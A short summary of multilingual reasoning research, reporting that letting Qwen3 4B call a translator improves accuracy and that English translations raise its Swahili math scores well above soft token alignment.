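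Translating a question into English can help a model answer it without teaching the model the original language. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* reports that training Qwen3 4B to call a translator when needed raised average accuracy 8.4 points above standard reinforcement learning. When Kang and colleagues supplied English translations of similar school problems, the same model solved 88.0% of the Swahili ones, compared with 53.5% after soft token alignment. Most of the errors that remain after alignment therefore probably occur because the model still can't understand the Swahili.
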